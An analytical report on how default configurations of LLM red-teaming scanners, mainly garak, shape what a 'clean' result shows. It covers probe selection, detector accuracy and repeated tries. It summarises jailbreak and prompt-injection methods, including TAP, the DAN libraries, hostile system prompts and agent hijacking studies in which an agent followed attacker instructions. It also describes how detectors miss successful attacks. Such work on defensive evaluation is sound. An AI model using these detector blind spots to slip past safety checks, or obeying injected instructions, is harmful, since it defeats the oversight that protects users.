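garak's core configuration file gives the encoding probes one set of hidden texts, and NVIDIA's Auditor configuration adds a second, for attacks that plant code in web pages.

### Moving lists and frozen lists

Auditor's default lists whole modules, so it can change when garak does. The configuration NVIDIA documented in autumn 2025 had the same three repeats and the same entries, except for `xss` in place of `web_injection`. But it made only about 29,000 requests, a little over a third of the later figure.

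The default gained at least two probes between the two releases, one that uses the Atbash cipher and one that floods the model with repeated words. At garak's usual cap of 256 prompts, they would add about 1,500 requests, so most of the 50,000 extra requests must have another source. NVIDIA doesn't explain the increase. A company that ran "the Auditor default" in both releases can't assume that a change in its score reflects a change in its model.

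NVIDIA also packages garak for another product, NeMo Evaluator, with a fixed list of probes. The container that NVIDIA offers, on a page updated in March 2026, lists 76 probes individually. All 76 match probes in Auditor's default, a few under older names. Auditor's default has ten more, nine of them from tier 1. Those nine include four web attacks and three probes that check whether a model invents software packages. A fixed list makes scans easier to compare over time, but it omits new probes until somebody edits it.

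In version 26.3 of the same tool on PyPI, the public library of Python software, NVIDIA includes no list and leaves the probe setting blank, so garak runs its active probes. According to the two pages, the same command can therefore run different tests depending on where the user got the tool.

Both versions turn on garak's extended detectors, which makes the grading more thorough than in a plain garak scan. They also cut off answers at 150 tokens, or roughly 110 words. If a model starts with a long preamble, its answer may be cut off before the harmful part, and the detector checks only the text it receives. Both also use a low temperature of 0.1, which makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike, so repeating the prompt is less likely to expose a rare failure. Users can check these settings in advance with the `--dry_run` option, which prints the final configuration without starting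 a scan.

### What "all" means on NVIDIA's platform

In NVIDIA's later *Configuration Schema* for the platform, a new configuration instead defaults to `all` probes with five repeats. NVIDIA defines `all` as "every probe in the garak library" and says that a module's name selects every probe in that module.

In Auditor, `all` very probably means all active probes. Auditor calls whichever version of garak is on the machine, so garak's selection rules should apply. Under those rules, a module's name selects only its active probes, and the same limit applies when the user leaves the selection unspecified. NVIDIA's table also supports this reading. The packaged default names the whole `latentinjection` module, but the table marks only 9 of its 17 probes as Default.

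One of NVIDIA's example configurations, `owasp-llm06-scan`, shows how this could mislead. It combines `all` with a tag for leaks of sensitive information. In the 26.3.0 table, 32 probes have that tag and 21 are marked Default. If garak's active flags match those marks, a scan named after the OWASP category runs about two thirds of the relevant probes. Nine of the 11 missing probes are longer versions of ones that run, so the loss is smaller than it looks. The other two are a database attack and a set of questions about hazardous information.

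NVIDIA describes the `lite` setting as running "only fast probe variants" and advises users to turn it off to include slower, more thorough probes. According to garak's guide, however, the setting only controls whether garak warns that the run might not be very thorough. Unless Auditor also uses the setting to select probes, a user who turns it off runs the same probes and no longer sees the warning.

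The platform also has two defaults. NVIDIA's *Manage Audit Configurations* explains that installation creates a configuration, `system/default`, which users can run directly. If a user instead creates a configuration and specifies only its name, it gets the schema's values. Based on the documentation, someone who reports using the defaults could have run either the packaged list with three repeats or `all` with five.

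Editing a configuration can bring the defaults back. An update replaces every block of settings, and any block the user omits returns to its default. Suppose a team has built a scan of 12 chosen probes and later wants ten repeats instead of five. If the team sends only the new number, the probe selection goes back to `all`. Somebody would probably notice that the scan takes far longer, but it would be much harder to spot that any inactive probes among the 12 had been dropped.

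### Red Hat's replacement scan

Red Hat's risk assessment for OpenShift AI, its platform for running AI models, uses garak as an engine but replaces nearly everything else. By default, it selects six probes, none of which appears in NVIDIA's table of 178 probes. The feature grew out of Red Hat's purchase of Chatterbox Labs and is a technology preview, which Red Hat doesn't recommend for production use.

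A language model writes test prompts in eight categories of harm: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, violence, fraud, sexual content, misinformation and self-harm. The assessment first sends each prompt unchanged. As long as the target keeps refusing, the assessment tries a hostile system prompt, then variations on that system prompt, then a translation into Chinese, and finally a live version of TAP, the attack in which one model keeps rewriting prompts in response to the target's answers. Each technique gets two answers per prompt, and a separate model judges them.

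In some ways this is a harder test than garak's own default, which includes TAP prompts only as stored copies to replay. It also starts with the plain harmful requests that garak's default mostly leaves out. But it lacks garak's standard tests for commands hidden in documents, repeated training text and invented software packages. Two companies could each report a scan "powered by garak" without having run any of the same probes.

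Red Hat's main result is the share of prompts that succeeded under any technique, so skipping a technique tends to make a model look safer. Suppose that of 80 prompts, 8 succeed unchanged, 20 with a hostile system prompt, 6 in translation and 10 with TAP, for an attack success rate of 55%. If an administrator skipped translation, perhaps because the cluster has no internet access, those six prompts would go straight to TAP, which may or may not succeed with them, and the rate would be between 47.5% and 55%. The report breaks results down by technique, so a careful reader could notice that translation is missing, but the headline figure has the same name in both cases.

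Two other defaults affect the score. If the target returns an error code, the assessment counts the prompt as refused without running the judge. That makes sense if a guardrail blocks requests by returning errors, but an overloaded server would also look safe. Unless the user names other models, the judge model also writes TAP's attacks and evaluates their progress, so any kind of harm it fails to recognise could go unnoticed at every stage.

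### Ready-made benchmarks

Red Hat's more general evaluation service, EvalHub, offers garak as a set of 12 benchmarks. Users can also choose from a menu of suites that combine several benchmarks. Red Hat's *Evaluate LLMs with EvalHub* gives `safety-and-fairness-v1` as an example of a suite that might include garak scans, but the built-in version lists only six tests of truthfulness, toxic language, bias and ethics. The other built-in safety suite has no garak scan either. Each suite can return an overall pass, so a team could pass a safety suite without testing any jailbreaks.

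TrustyAI, the open-source project behind these evaluation features, also connects garak to Llama Stack, a framework for building AI applications. The opening example in TrustyAI's *Out-Of-Tree Llama Stack provider for Garak Red-teaming* runs a benchmark named `quick`. TrustyAI described this benchmark in release 0.2.0 as three test probes that take about five minutes, and in another version of the page as "Essential security checks". Anyone who runs the example just to check that the software works also completes what is nominally a security scan.

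The names of the larger benchmarks don't determine what they contain. TrustyAI listed the running time of its benchmark for the OWASP list as about eight hours in one version and about two hours in release 0.2.0, under the same name. The difference could come from faster processing or from fewer prompts.

### GenAIScript and an assistant's connector

The defaults of two tools can also combine to reduce what gets tested. Microsoft's GenAIScript, which falls back on promptfoo's default plugins, also turns off promptfoo's remote generation by default, according to Microsoft's *Red Team*. In the worst case, that cuts the default scan from an estimated 510 tests to 50. Neither default is unreasonable by itself, but promptfoo's maintainers chose their preset for a tool that can normally use the remote service.

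Microsoft mentions the limitation and tells users who want the remote service to run promptfoo directly with the configuration that GenAIScript generates. In Microsoft's sample script, the field for the application's purpose contains only "You are a malicious user," although the advice just below it is to state who the user is, what data they may use and what actions they may take. A developer who copies the sample gives promptfoo almost no information about the application.

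The smallest example is a connector that lets an AI assistant run garak. Glama's *run_attack* reproduces the connector's code. The assistant supplies the type of model, the model's name and a probe. The connector sets one generation per prompt and applies garak's `fast` configuration, which skips the extended detectors. The probe the assistant names on the command line overrides the selection of light probes in `fast`.

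The assistant has no field for the number of repeats, so a user who asks it for a thorough scan still gets one try per prompt unless someone edits the code. Glama describes the output as a list of vulnerabilities, which the assistant will probably summarize in a sentence or two. A user who reads "no vulnerabilities found" has no reason to suspect that the connector tried each prompt only once.

### What reaches the final report

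By default, the same scanner can run very different tests depending on the product around it:

| Product | Default tests | Times each prompt is sent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| garak itself | All active probes | 5 |
| NVIDIA Auditor 26.3.0, packaged configuration | 86 probes | 3 |
| NVIDIA platform, new configuration | `all`, very probably meaning active probes | 5 |
| NVIDIA Evaluator, container | 76 named probes | garak's own value |
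| NVIDIA Evaluator, PyPI version 26.3 | All active probes | garak's own value |
| Red Hat risk assessment | 6 probes that are not in NVIDIA's table | 2 |
| Glama's listed connector | One probe, which the assistant names | 1 |

Some outputs show more of this than others. TrustyAI's newer release reports results by probe and gives the number of probes alongside its overall score, so a reader could at least see that a scan had only three. EvalHub's summary is less detailed. Red Hat's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) includes a sample from a guardrail test that doesn't involve garak, and each row has the benchmark's name, a provider code, a metric and a value. To learn which data a benchmark used, the reader has to look up the benchmark, which Red Hat calls "effectively an evaluation preset".

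None of the outputs these companies describe lists the tests a product left out. NVIDIA's platform also has an option, off by default, to hide modules in which the target passed everything. With the option on, a module missing from the summary may have passed or may never have run, so off is the safer default.

NVIDIA's *Safety for Agentic AI* is a template that includes a garak evaluation in a longer process that also retrains the model and packages the result for use. Someone who downloads the finished model might see only a line in its documentation saying that garak tested it. That line would be true whether garak ran 86 probes with three tries per prompt or one probe with a single try. To find out which, the reader would need the product's name and version, the garak version inside it, and the final list of probes.

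## What does a default scan miss, and what can a clean result show?

A scan that finds no successful attacks has three possible explanations. The system may resist the attacks, the scanner may not have run the test that would have exposed a weakness, or the detector may have missed a successful attack. The pass rate is 100% in all three cases. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know which probes ran, how many answers they collected and how often the detectors are wrong.

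No published study appears to compare the findings of garak's default scan with those of a fuller scan on the same model. The best indirect evidence comes from the tags on garak's probes, which show some of what the default scan misses, and from experiments with other test suites.

### Risks without a test

Many of garak's probes have tags that refer by number to OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition changed the order of the list, and NVIDIA doesn't name the edition in the table for Auditor 26.3.0. The groupings fit the 2023 edition. For instance, probes that try to extract private data or memorised text have the tag `llm06`, and sensitive information disclosure was sixth on the 2023 list but second on the 2025 one.

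Counting the probes under each tag gives these totals:

| Tag | Risk in the 2023 list | Probes with the tag | Of these, in NVIDIA's default scan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `llm01` | Prompt injection | 80 | 36 |
| `llm02` | Insecure output handling | 24 | 19 |
| `llm03` | Training data poisoning | 0 | 0 |
| `llm04` | Model denial of service | 1 | 1 |
| `llm05` | Supply chain vulnerabilities | 8 | 2 |
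| `llm06` | Sensitive information disclosure | 32 | 21 |
| `llm07` | Insecure plugin design | 0 | 0 |
| `llm08` | Excessive agency | 0 | 0 |
| `llm09` | Overreliance | 16 | 10 |
| `llm10` | Model theft | 21 | 10 |

Changing the defaults wouldn't help with the three empty rows, because the table has no probes for them. Some of this gap is unavoidable. Training data poisoning is tampering with the material a model learns from, and a tester who doesn't know what to look for is unlikely to find it by sending prompts. Insecure plugins and excessive agency depend on the tools an application gives its model, and a bare model has none. garak's AgentBreaker probe tests such tools, but it isn't in this table and is off by default.

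A reader who looks up the tag `llm06` in the 2025 OWASP list will find excessive agency, and may take a clean result as evidence about a risk that the scan didn't test. Some probes, including the stored TAP jailbreaks and the malware requests, have no OWASP tag, so a user who selects tests by OWASP category leaves them out.

A clean result doesn't show how a system would handle kinds of attack that the scan left out. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives an example. CAISI started with the default scenarios in AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments for testing whether an attacker can take over an AI agent. It then added three kinds of malicious task that AgentDojo hadn't covered: running a program from an untrusted source, sending out users' data in bulk, and writing personalised phishing emails.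 The agent, which ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, frequently followed the attacker's instructions in all three.

A library of known attacks also can't uncover a type of risk that nobody has described. For this reason, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives NVIDIA 0% for open-ended red-teaming by third parties, although the company's safety framework describes garak. To earn credit, NVIDIA would have to bring in qualified experts to look for risks it hadn't considered. The grade assesses NVIDIA's commitments, not how well garak scans for known weaknesses.

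A laboratory experiment with a static analysis tool suggests that adding tests isn't the only way to improve on a default. Forty people from industry and universities had 15 minutes to decide which of the tool's warnings were genuine. Half could choose the rules and the parts of the program to check, and could rerun the tool with different choices. The other half got a single run with every rule switched on. The group that could configure the tool resolved the warnings more effectively. Since the default already included everything, configuring meant narrowing the analysis. The experiment therefore supports fitting a scan to its target, but it doesn't show that switching on garak's inactive probes would reveal more.

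### Stored attacks and adaptive attacks

A scan can include the right category and still test it too weakly. Several of garak's default jailbreak probes replay stored prompts, whereas a real attacker can read the model's answers and try something else.

CAISI measured this difference on a single model. The Claude agent carried out the malicious task in 11% of cases when tested with the strongest attack already in AgentDojo. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in one simulated workplace, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so they didn't depend on details of the one where the testers developed them.

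Defences added to a model show an even larger gap. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 of them. Most of their developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against fixed prompts or weak automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues tuned their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences against prompt injection, the success rate rose from as little as 1% with AgentDojo's static attacks to more than 95%. The team also checked by hand that the successful attacks weren't just exploiting the scoring.

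A later study, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), also found a large gap, although its figures are lower. For the defences that did best against AgentDojo's built-in attacks, those attacks had low success rates, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time.

These figures can't be used directly to correct garak's results. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, which many real attackers lack. They also studied defences, and the gap between old and new attacks is probably widest for a defence built and tested around known attacks. A model whose developers had never seen the stored prompts might show a smaller gap. But garak's prompts are public, so developers can train a model to refuse them, either deliberately or by including them in a larger collection of training data. A high pass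 rate could then mean mainly that the model has learned these particular prompts.

A stored attack that succeeds is much stronger evidence than one that fails. If a jailbreak from an old file works on a new model, the weakness is real and anyone can exploit it with little effort, whereas a failure shows only that this version of the jailbreak doesn't work. The default jailbreaks in promptfoo adapt to the target, so a clean result from them is better evidence that the model resists jailbreaks, though it covers only the attempts promptfoo made.

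### Failures that don't occur during the scan

A model's answers vary, so it may have a weakness and still pass the test for it by luck. The chance that *n* independent tries all come back clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the attack's success rate per try.

| Success rate per try | Chance of missing it in 5 tries | In 25 tries | In 100 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 95% | 78% | 37% |
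| 5% | 77% | 28% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 59% | 7% | Below 0.01% |

At garak's default of five generations per prompt, a scan will usually miss a prompt that works one time in ten and nearly always miss one that works one time in a hundred. To have a 95% chance of seeing the second prompt succeed at least once, a tester would have to send it 299 times.

Attackers can repeat their attempts too. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* describes an attack that works on 1% of tries. Its success rate is about 1% with one try per target, but 98% with 392 tries per target if any success counts. Both figures are correct, but the second is more relevant if an application lets people try as often as they like.

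Clean answers also set an upper limit on a prompt's plausible failure rate. A prompt that fails 45% of the time would still give five clean answers in a row about 5% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, five clean answers therefore rule out only failure rates above 45% for that prompt.

Pooling many prompts gives a much tighter limit. A probe at garak's cap sends 256 prompts five times each, and if all 1,280 answers are clean, the upper limit on the average failure rate is about 0.23%. This limit holds even if some prompts are more dangerous than others, as long as the answers are independent and the detector is accurate. At a 0.23% failure rate, an attacker who tried a thousand times would still have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

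More importantly, the limit applies only to the prompts in the scan. Suppose that 3 of the roughly 700 jailbreaks in garak's DAN library work on a model every time and the rest never do. If the 256 in the default scan are a random sample, there is about a 25% chance that all three are left out. The scan would then return 1,280 clean answers, five for each prompt. Running the same prompts a hundred times each would return 25,600 clean answers and still miss the weakness, because only different prompts would reveal it.

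For jailbreaks that aren't in the library, the calculation gives no limit. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate estimates an underlying quantity, which is well defined only if the tester specifies what counts as success, which harmful requests are of interest and under what conditions the attacker works. More data reduces sampling error, the gap between the estimate and that quantity, but it can't fix a test that measures the wrong quantity, such as resistance to last year's jailbreaks when the question is about next year's.

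How much repeating a prompt reveals also depends on the target's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts at a range of temperatures. The average success rate on a single try stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but individual prompts' success rates became much more varied. Two scans with similar averages can therefore differ in how much an attacker would gain by repeating prompts.

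CAISI's results also show that some attacks succeed much more easily than others. For five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. If every attack had a 57% chance on each attempt, all of them would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts, so some must have kept failing while others succeeded easily. An average can hide this variation. The tasks also differed in how much damage they could do, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom.

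### Failures that the detector misses

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024), the first hands-on comparison of these tools, found errors in all four it tested. The researchers ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval (Meta's tool, which specialises in code) against four models, labelled more than a thousand answers by hand, and compared their labels with the tools' verdicts.

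The highest margin of error for any combination of attack type and model was 26.4% for garak, 22.7% for PyRIT, 19.8% for CyberSecEval and 15.6% for Giskard. Brokman and colleagues equate garak's figure with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. They still considered PyRIT the most reliable overall. Its 22.7% figure comes from a set of only 20 prompts.

Some errors were trivial. One garak detector searched for the text "ANTI-DAN:" as a sign that the model had adopted a forbidden persona. A model wrote "ANTI-DAN here!", without the colon, and passed. Detectors that used a language model made different mistakes. When a model gave two answers to the same request, first a refusal and then harmful instructions, PyRIT's judge identified the harmful part but still classed the whole response as a refusal.

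These versions are now two years old, and the same Fujitsu research group has since tested a later garak release, 0.13.2. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran 25 categories of garak's attacks against three models and scored about 23,000 answers twice, once with garak's default detectors and once with a language model as judge. The two verdicts differed on more than 5% of the answers in 22 categories, and on more than half of the answers in six of those.

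To see which was right, Erez and colleagues had a second language model check the answers in those 22 categories. garak's default detectors agreed with it 72% of the time and the judge 89%. The checking model isn't infallible either, but it agreed with a human on 93% of a sample of 200 answers. The averages hide large differences between categories:

| Category in garak | Accuracy of the default detectors | Accuracy of the language-model judge |
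| --- | --- | --- |
| False claims (`misleading`) | 2% | 94% |
| Malware requests | 21% | 95% |
| Endless repetition (`divergence`) | 37% | 100% |
| DAN jailbreaks | 66% | 92% |
| Repeating training text | 88% | 79% |
| Impossible questions (`snowball`) | 99% | 99% |

An accuracy of 2% is too low to be random error, since guessing would do far better. This suggests that the detector for false claims either has a fault or defines failure differently from Erez and colleagues.

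Accuracy alone doesn't tell a reader whether to distrust a clean result, because it lumps missed failures together with false alarms. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, counted them separately. They applied eight evaluators to the same 1,040 answers from two older Llama models under one automated attack. A human annotator had found 48 successful attacks among them. Four of the eight did as follows:

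| Evaluator | Successful attacks missed, out of 48 | Other answers counted as successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |

OpenAI Moderation would report an attack success rate of 5.6%, close to the human figure of 4.6%, even though it found only 13 of the 48 successes. Its false alarms happened to make up for the successes it missed. The search for refusal phrases works much like the detector in garak's active DanInTheWild probe, which counts any answer without a recognisable refusal as a hit. This kind of detector raises many false alarms but misses few successes, so a clean result from it is stronger evidence that the attacks failed than a clean result from a detector that looks for a specific marker.

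Some disagreements were about definitions. Many of the missed successes answered requests for misinformation, which OpenAI Moderation has no category for, so it could catch them only by accident. The success rate also depended on the cutoff. When a judge scored answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 and above counted as successes and 1.3% if only 5s did. Wan and colleagues had a single annotator, so their human labels are one reasonable standard rather than the truth.

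Language-model judges don't fully solve the problem. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), judges did only slightly better than chance on average across 6,442 human-verified samples. This is much worse than the 89% that Erez and colleagues measured, probably because the material differed. Attacks can produce garbled or unusual answers that judges aren't trained to recognise. The judges overestimated attack success overall, which makes a falsely clean report less likely, but judges this inaccurate presumably miss many failures too.

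Detector errors make the problem of too few tries worse. Suppose a prompt draws a harmful answer 10% of the time and the detector recognises 70% of harmful answers. Each try then has a 7% chance of a reported hit, and five tries will all look clean about 70% of the time, compared with 59% with a perfect detector.

garak's maintainers now measure some of these errors themselves. According to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, they test detectors on answers with known labels, taken partly from people and partly from language models. An example results file from January 2026 covers 38 detectors, and the maintainers state that they haven't evaluated all of them.

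For a clean result, the most useful published figure is recall, the share of real failures that a detector finds. The maintainers instead rank detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of reported hits that are real). A detector that never raises a false alarm but misses half of all failures has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Its F1 is 2 × (1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, which garak classes as "Good".

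### garak's safeguards against overreading

garak's reports include several features that discourage readers from taking a pass rate at face value. They work best when the scan has found something.

According to garak's reporting guide, garak by default adds a 95% confidence interval to any result with at least 30 answers. If it has measured the detector's accuracy, it widens the interval to allow for the detector's mistakes. Otherwise, it assumes the detector is perfect. It calculates the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the answers it collected and measuring how much the failure rate varies. If all 30 answers passed, every new sample also consists of passes, so a standard bootstrap gives an interval from 0% to 0%. But 30 independent clean answers are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%. Unless garak handles this case separately, its interval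 understates the uncertainty of a clean result.

Measuring the hit rate over all of a prompt's tries keeps a jailbreak that works once in five attempts from looking minor. If there were no hits, this rate is also zero.

When garak can't score an answer, it leaves it out of the total. In scans organised by the behaviour each attack tries to produce, if none of the answers for a behaviour can be scored, the result appears as 0 out of 0, so a reader can distinguish it from a pass.

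garak's relative score compares a model's result with those of a reference set. The maintainers choose recent models of various sizes for this set, with no more than two from the same company. The score shows whether a result is unusual compared with those models, so a high score doesn't show that a model is safe. The reference models' average pass rate on the past-tense jailbreak was 30.6%, and a model that passes 60% of the time gets a relative score of about 1.4. garak's guide describes anything over 1 as "much better than average", yet the attack works on this model 40% of the time.

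garak converts both the pass rate and the relative score into grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). When it combines grades, it uses the lowest one so that a single serious failure in a group remains visible. The model in the past-tense example therefore can't get a top grade for doing better than other models if its pass rate earns a lower grade.

For users who want a single number for a whole run, garak calculates a tier-based score. It takes the lower of the two grades for each combination of probe and detector, then works out the harmonic mean for each of tiers 1 and 2. It averages the two means, giving tier 1 twice the weight, and rounds to one decimal place. The harmonic mean pulls the score towards the worst results. Suppose tier 1 has four results graded 5 and one graded 1, and every result in tier 2 is a 4. The ordinary mean for tier 1 would be 4.2, but the harmonic mean is 5 / (1/5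 + 1/5 + 1/5 + 1/5 + 1/1), or about 2.8. The overall score is (2 × 2.8 + 4) / 3, or 3.2.

Now suppose that the failing probe was inactive and never ran. Tier 1 then has four results, all graded 5, and the overall score rises to 4.7. Because the harmonic mean penalises failures heavily, leaving out a test the model would have failed can raise the score a lot. garak prints a checksum with the score, and if two runs have different checksums, their scores aren't comparable. But a reader with only one score has no way to tell that it would have been 3.2 if the probe had run.

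Derczynski proposed this score instead of a percentage because "100% sounds like a target is fully secure", which garak can never show. The maximum score of 5.0 could easily give the same impression. garak's maintainers evidently see the danger, since they describe relying on the score instead of the full report as a security risk "without exceptions" in their guide.

### How much a clean result is worth

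A clean scan is still evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the scan was to find a weakness if there was one. Suppose half the systems of some type have a certain weakness, and the scan never raises false alarms. If the scan would detect the weakness 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability that a system has it from 50% to about 5%. If the scan would detect it only 30% of the time, the probability falls to about 41%. If the scan has no test for it, the probability stays at 50%.

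One scan can provide good evidence about one weakness, weaker evidence about another, and none about a third. Suppose DanInTheWild finds no hits in 1,280 answers, meaning every answer looked like a refusal. That is good evidence that the 256 jailbreaks it tried seldom work on the model as the tester set it up. The same scan might also include a clean result from a detector with poor recall, which is weaker evidence, and the scan provides no evidence about attacks on an agent's tools.

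Clean results are also useful for checking whether a change to a model worked. If a team runs the same version of garak with the same settings before and after retraining its model, and a probe goes from 40 hits to none, the retraining probably fixed the weakness for those prompts. Some detector errors will be the same in both runs and matter less to the comparison, but retraining can change the style of the answers enough to cause new ones.

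None of these studies traces a harmful decision to misplaced trust in a clean default scan, so the risk of false assurance is inferred. The inference is fairly strong because default scans leave out relevant tests, detectors miss failures, and companies use the results. NVIDIA, for example, describes garak in its safety framework as "a highest-priority assessment of models before release". But NVIDIA may well run far more than the default, and a team that knows its scanner's limits can combine it with other tests. Documenting a case would require records of a clean default scan, a decision to release the system because of it, and a later failure that one of the omitted probes can reproduce.

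## Which designs make a default less likely to mislead?

The value of a clean result depends on how likely the scan was to find a weakness, but AI scanners don't report that likelihood. Garak's developers compare their tool to Nmap, a network scanner that comes much closer to providing this information. Nmap's default scan also skips most possible tests, but its developers have measured how much it finds.

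### Nmap's thousand ports

A port is a numbered channel through which a computer accepts network connections, and an attacker may be able to get in through an open one. The two main protocols, TCP and UDP, have 65,536 port numbers each. By default, Nmap checks the 1,000 that are most often open in each protocol the user scans. According to Nmap's *Port Selection Data and Strategies*, this catches roughly 93% of open TCP ports and 49% of open UDP ports. A fast option checks 100 ports and catches 78% for TCP and 39% for UDP. Scan time is roughly proportional to the number of ports, so scanning every TCP port to find the last 7% takes about 65 times as long as the default scan.

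For port scanning, at least, a short default list based on measurement worked better than a longer one. Fyodor (2008), the creator of Nmap, announced in *Nmap port frequency features added!* a cut in the default from 1,715 TCP ports to 1,000. Fyodor had scanned tens of millions of internet addresses and recorded how often each port was open. The new default was faster and often found more open ports, because the ports were better chosen.

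A default UDP scan misses about half of the open ports, though someone who knows only that Nmap checks "the top 1,000 ports" would probably expect similar coverage for TCP and UDP. The 2008 announcement, however, put UDP coverage at more than 95%. Neither source explains the difference, although UDP coverage is harder to measure because a scan often can't distinguish an open port from a filtered one.

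Coverage also varies between networks. On one large company's internal network, nnposter, a contributor to Nmap's mailing list, needed 4,313 ports to cover 95% of the open ones, nearly three times the 1,558 in Nmap's own figures. Nmap's port frequencies come from scans done in 2008, and Dan (2018) asked the mailing list for new data. According to Nmap's *Well Known Port List*, administrators can substitute their own version of the frequency file.

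Nmap can also print which ports it checked. In an example from Red Hat, the output starts with the number of ports, followed by the port numbers, so a reader can see whether a particular port was checked.

### Why AI scanners have no such percentage

Nmap's developers could calculate the 93% figure because they had a total to divide by: the number of ports is fixed, and a scan of all of them shows which are open. AI vulnerability scanners have no comparable total, because nobody can list every prompt that might get past a model. A prompt can also fail on one try and work on the next, and it may work in one application but not in another that uses the same model.

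Incident databases are an imperfect guide to which attacks happen most often, because some of their entries come from scanners. One entry in AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 passed 55 of 256 attempts (21.5%) on a garak probe that hides a command in a text for translation. If garak's maintainers chose active probes by counting such entries, they would tend to favor the probes that were already active, because more people run them.

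Reports of real attacks have other biases. A company may never notice that somebody talked its assistant into revealing an address, or may notice and not report it. Jailbreak collections, such as the library behind garak's DAN probes, show which prompts people shared, not how often each one worked. Maintainers can use both kinds of record to find attacks that their scanner lacks, but not to calculate a percentage like Nmap's. The best data is probably in the logs of companies that run AI services, which can contain both the attempts and the answers. To use it, several companies would have to share their counts and agree on what a successful attack is.

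To calculate relative scores, garak's maintainers already measure pass rates on a reference set of models. If they also ran every inactive probe on those models, they could calculate what share of the weaknesses found by the full library a default scan also finds. For example, if the full library found 40 distinct weaknesses and the default scan found 34, users would know that the default finds 85% of what garak can find on those models. The figure wouldn't cover attacks outside the library, but it would show how much the inactive probes add.

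### Five designs and the mistakes they prevent

Even without such a figure, maintainers can make a default harder to misread.

| Design | Cost to the user | Mistake it prevents | Problem that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named fast and thorough profiles | A long wait for the thorough one | Taking a quick scan for a full one | Neither may suit the application |
| Selection by importance | Accepting the maintainers' ranking | Spending limited time on minor tests | A low-ranked test may matter a great deal to this user |
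| A required choice before the first scan | A decision before seeing any results | Not knowing that there was a choice | The user may choose badly |
| Set-up from a description of the application | Writing the description and keeping it current | Running general tests on a specialised system | The scan may miss whatever the description leaves out |
| A report that lists what did not run | Time to read it | Treating an untested risk as one the system passed | The tests still haven't run |

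No published experiment appears to compare these designs in AI scanners, so the entries are inferences from how the tools work.

Profiles would probably take the least work to add. garak's configuration guide lists a `fast` configuration but no thorough one. People who type `fast` know that they are giving something up, but people who run the default may not realize that they are too. Part of a thorough profile would need no extra requests to the target, because extended detectors grade answers that garak has already collected. Raising the number of tries per prompt from five to ten, however, would roughly double the number of requests.

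Importance rankings work well for users who share the maintainers' priorities. garak's AgentBreaker is in tier 3, but a company whose assistant can spend money would probably rank it first.

Requiring users to choose at least shows them the alternatives. Promptfoo's setup page does this, but it also advises them to stick with "Default" when in doubt, so newcomers can easily avoid the decision. Without that advice, some of them might give up before testing anything, though nobody seems to have published figures on how many people abandon a scanner at this step. Questions about the application would probably put off fewer people than questions about tests, because most developers know whether their assistant reads documents or issues refunds, even if they have never heard of indirect prompt injection.

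### Selecting by behaviour

garak's context-aware scanning starts from the behaviour an attack seeks. The same behaviour can be a fault in one product and acceptable in another, as with violent scenes in a homework helper and in a tool for novelists. garak's maintainers therefore keep a list of behaviours and use the word "policy" for a record of which ones a model shows, or should show. Each behaviour can be allowed, forbidden or left open, and garak can compare two policies and list where they differ.

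An observed policy describes what the model does when nobody attacks it. This gives a baseline for judging whether an attack worked. If a model gives product keys to anyone who asks, a user who gets one by role-playing a grieving grandchild hasn't shown that the role-play works.

This design also has a default scope, which covers only the Safety branch of the list and leaves out the other three (Chat, Tasks and Meta). Under its selection grammar, garak can warn users who name a behaviour that no selected probe can take. It has no such warning for the default scope, so a user could believe that a scan covered the whole Safety branch when no probe used it.

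The maintainers acknowledge that they don't have complete tests for every behaviour on the list. Garak's introductory guide describes a command, `garak --list_intents`, that users can run before a scan to see a check mark next to each behaviour with detector or prompt content. After the scan, garak produces a table that crosses attack techniques with the behaviours they tried to elicit. The table includes only the combinations that garak ran, so users won't see an empty row for a technique that didn't run.

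### Starting from the application

Promptfoo recommends that users begin by describing the application's purpose. According to its best-practice guide, the description should cover the application's users, the data and tools they can access, and anything the system is forbidden to do. Promptfoo warns that without proper configuration, a scan "will miss vulnerabilities and produce unreliable results".

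An organisation's own rules are added separately. Promptfoo's configuration guide advises limiting each policy to one rule, naming the protected action or data and any exception, and including likely loopholes. For example, a refund rule with an exception for a manager-approved code is specific enough for a model to write attacks, perhaps using a fake code, and for a grader to recognise a failure.

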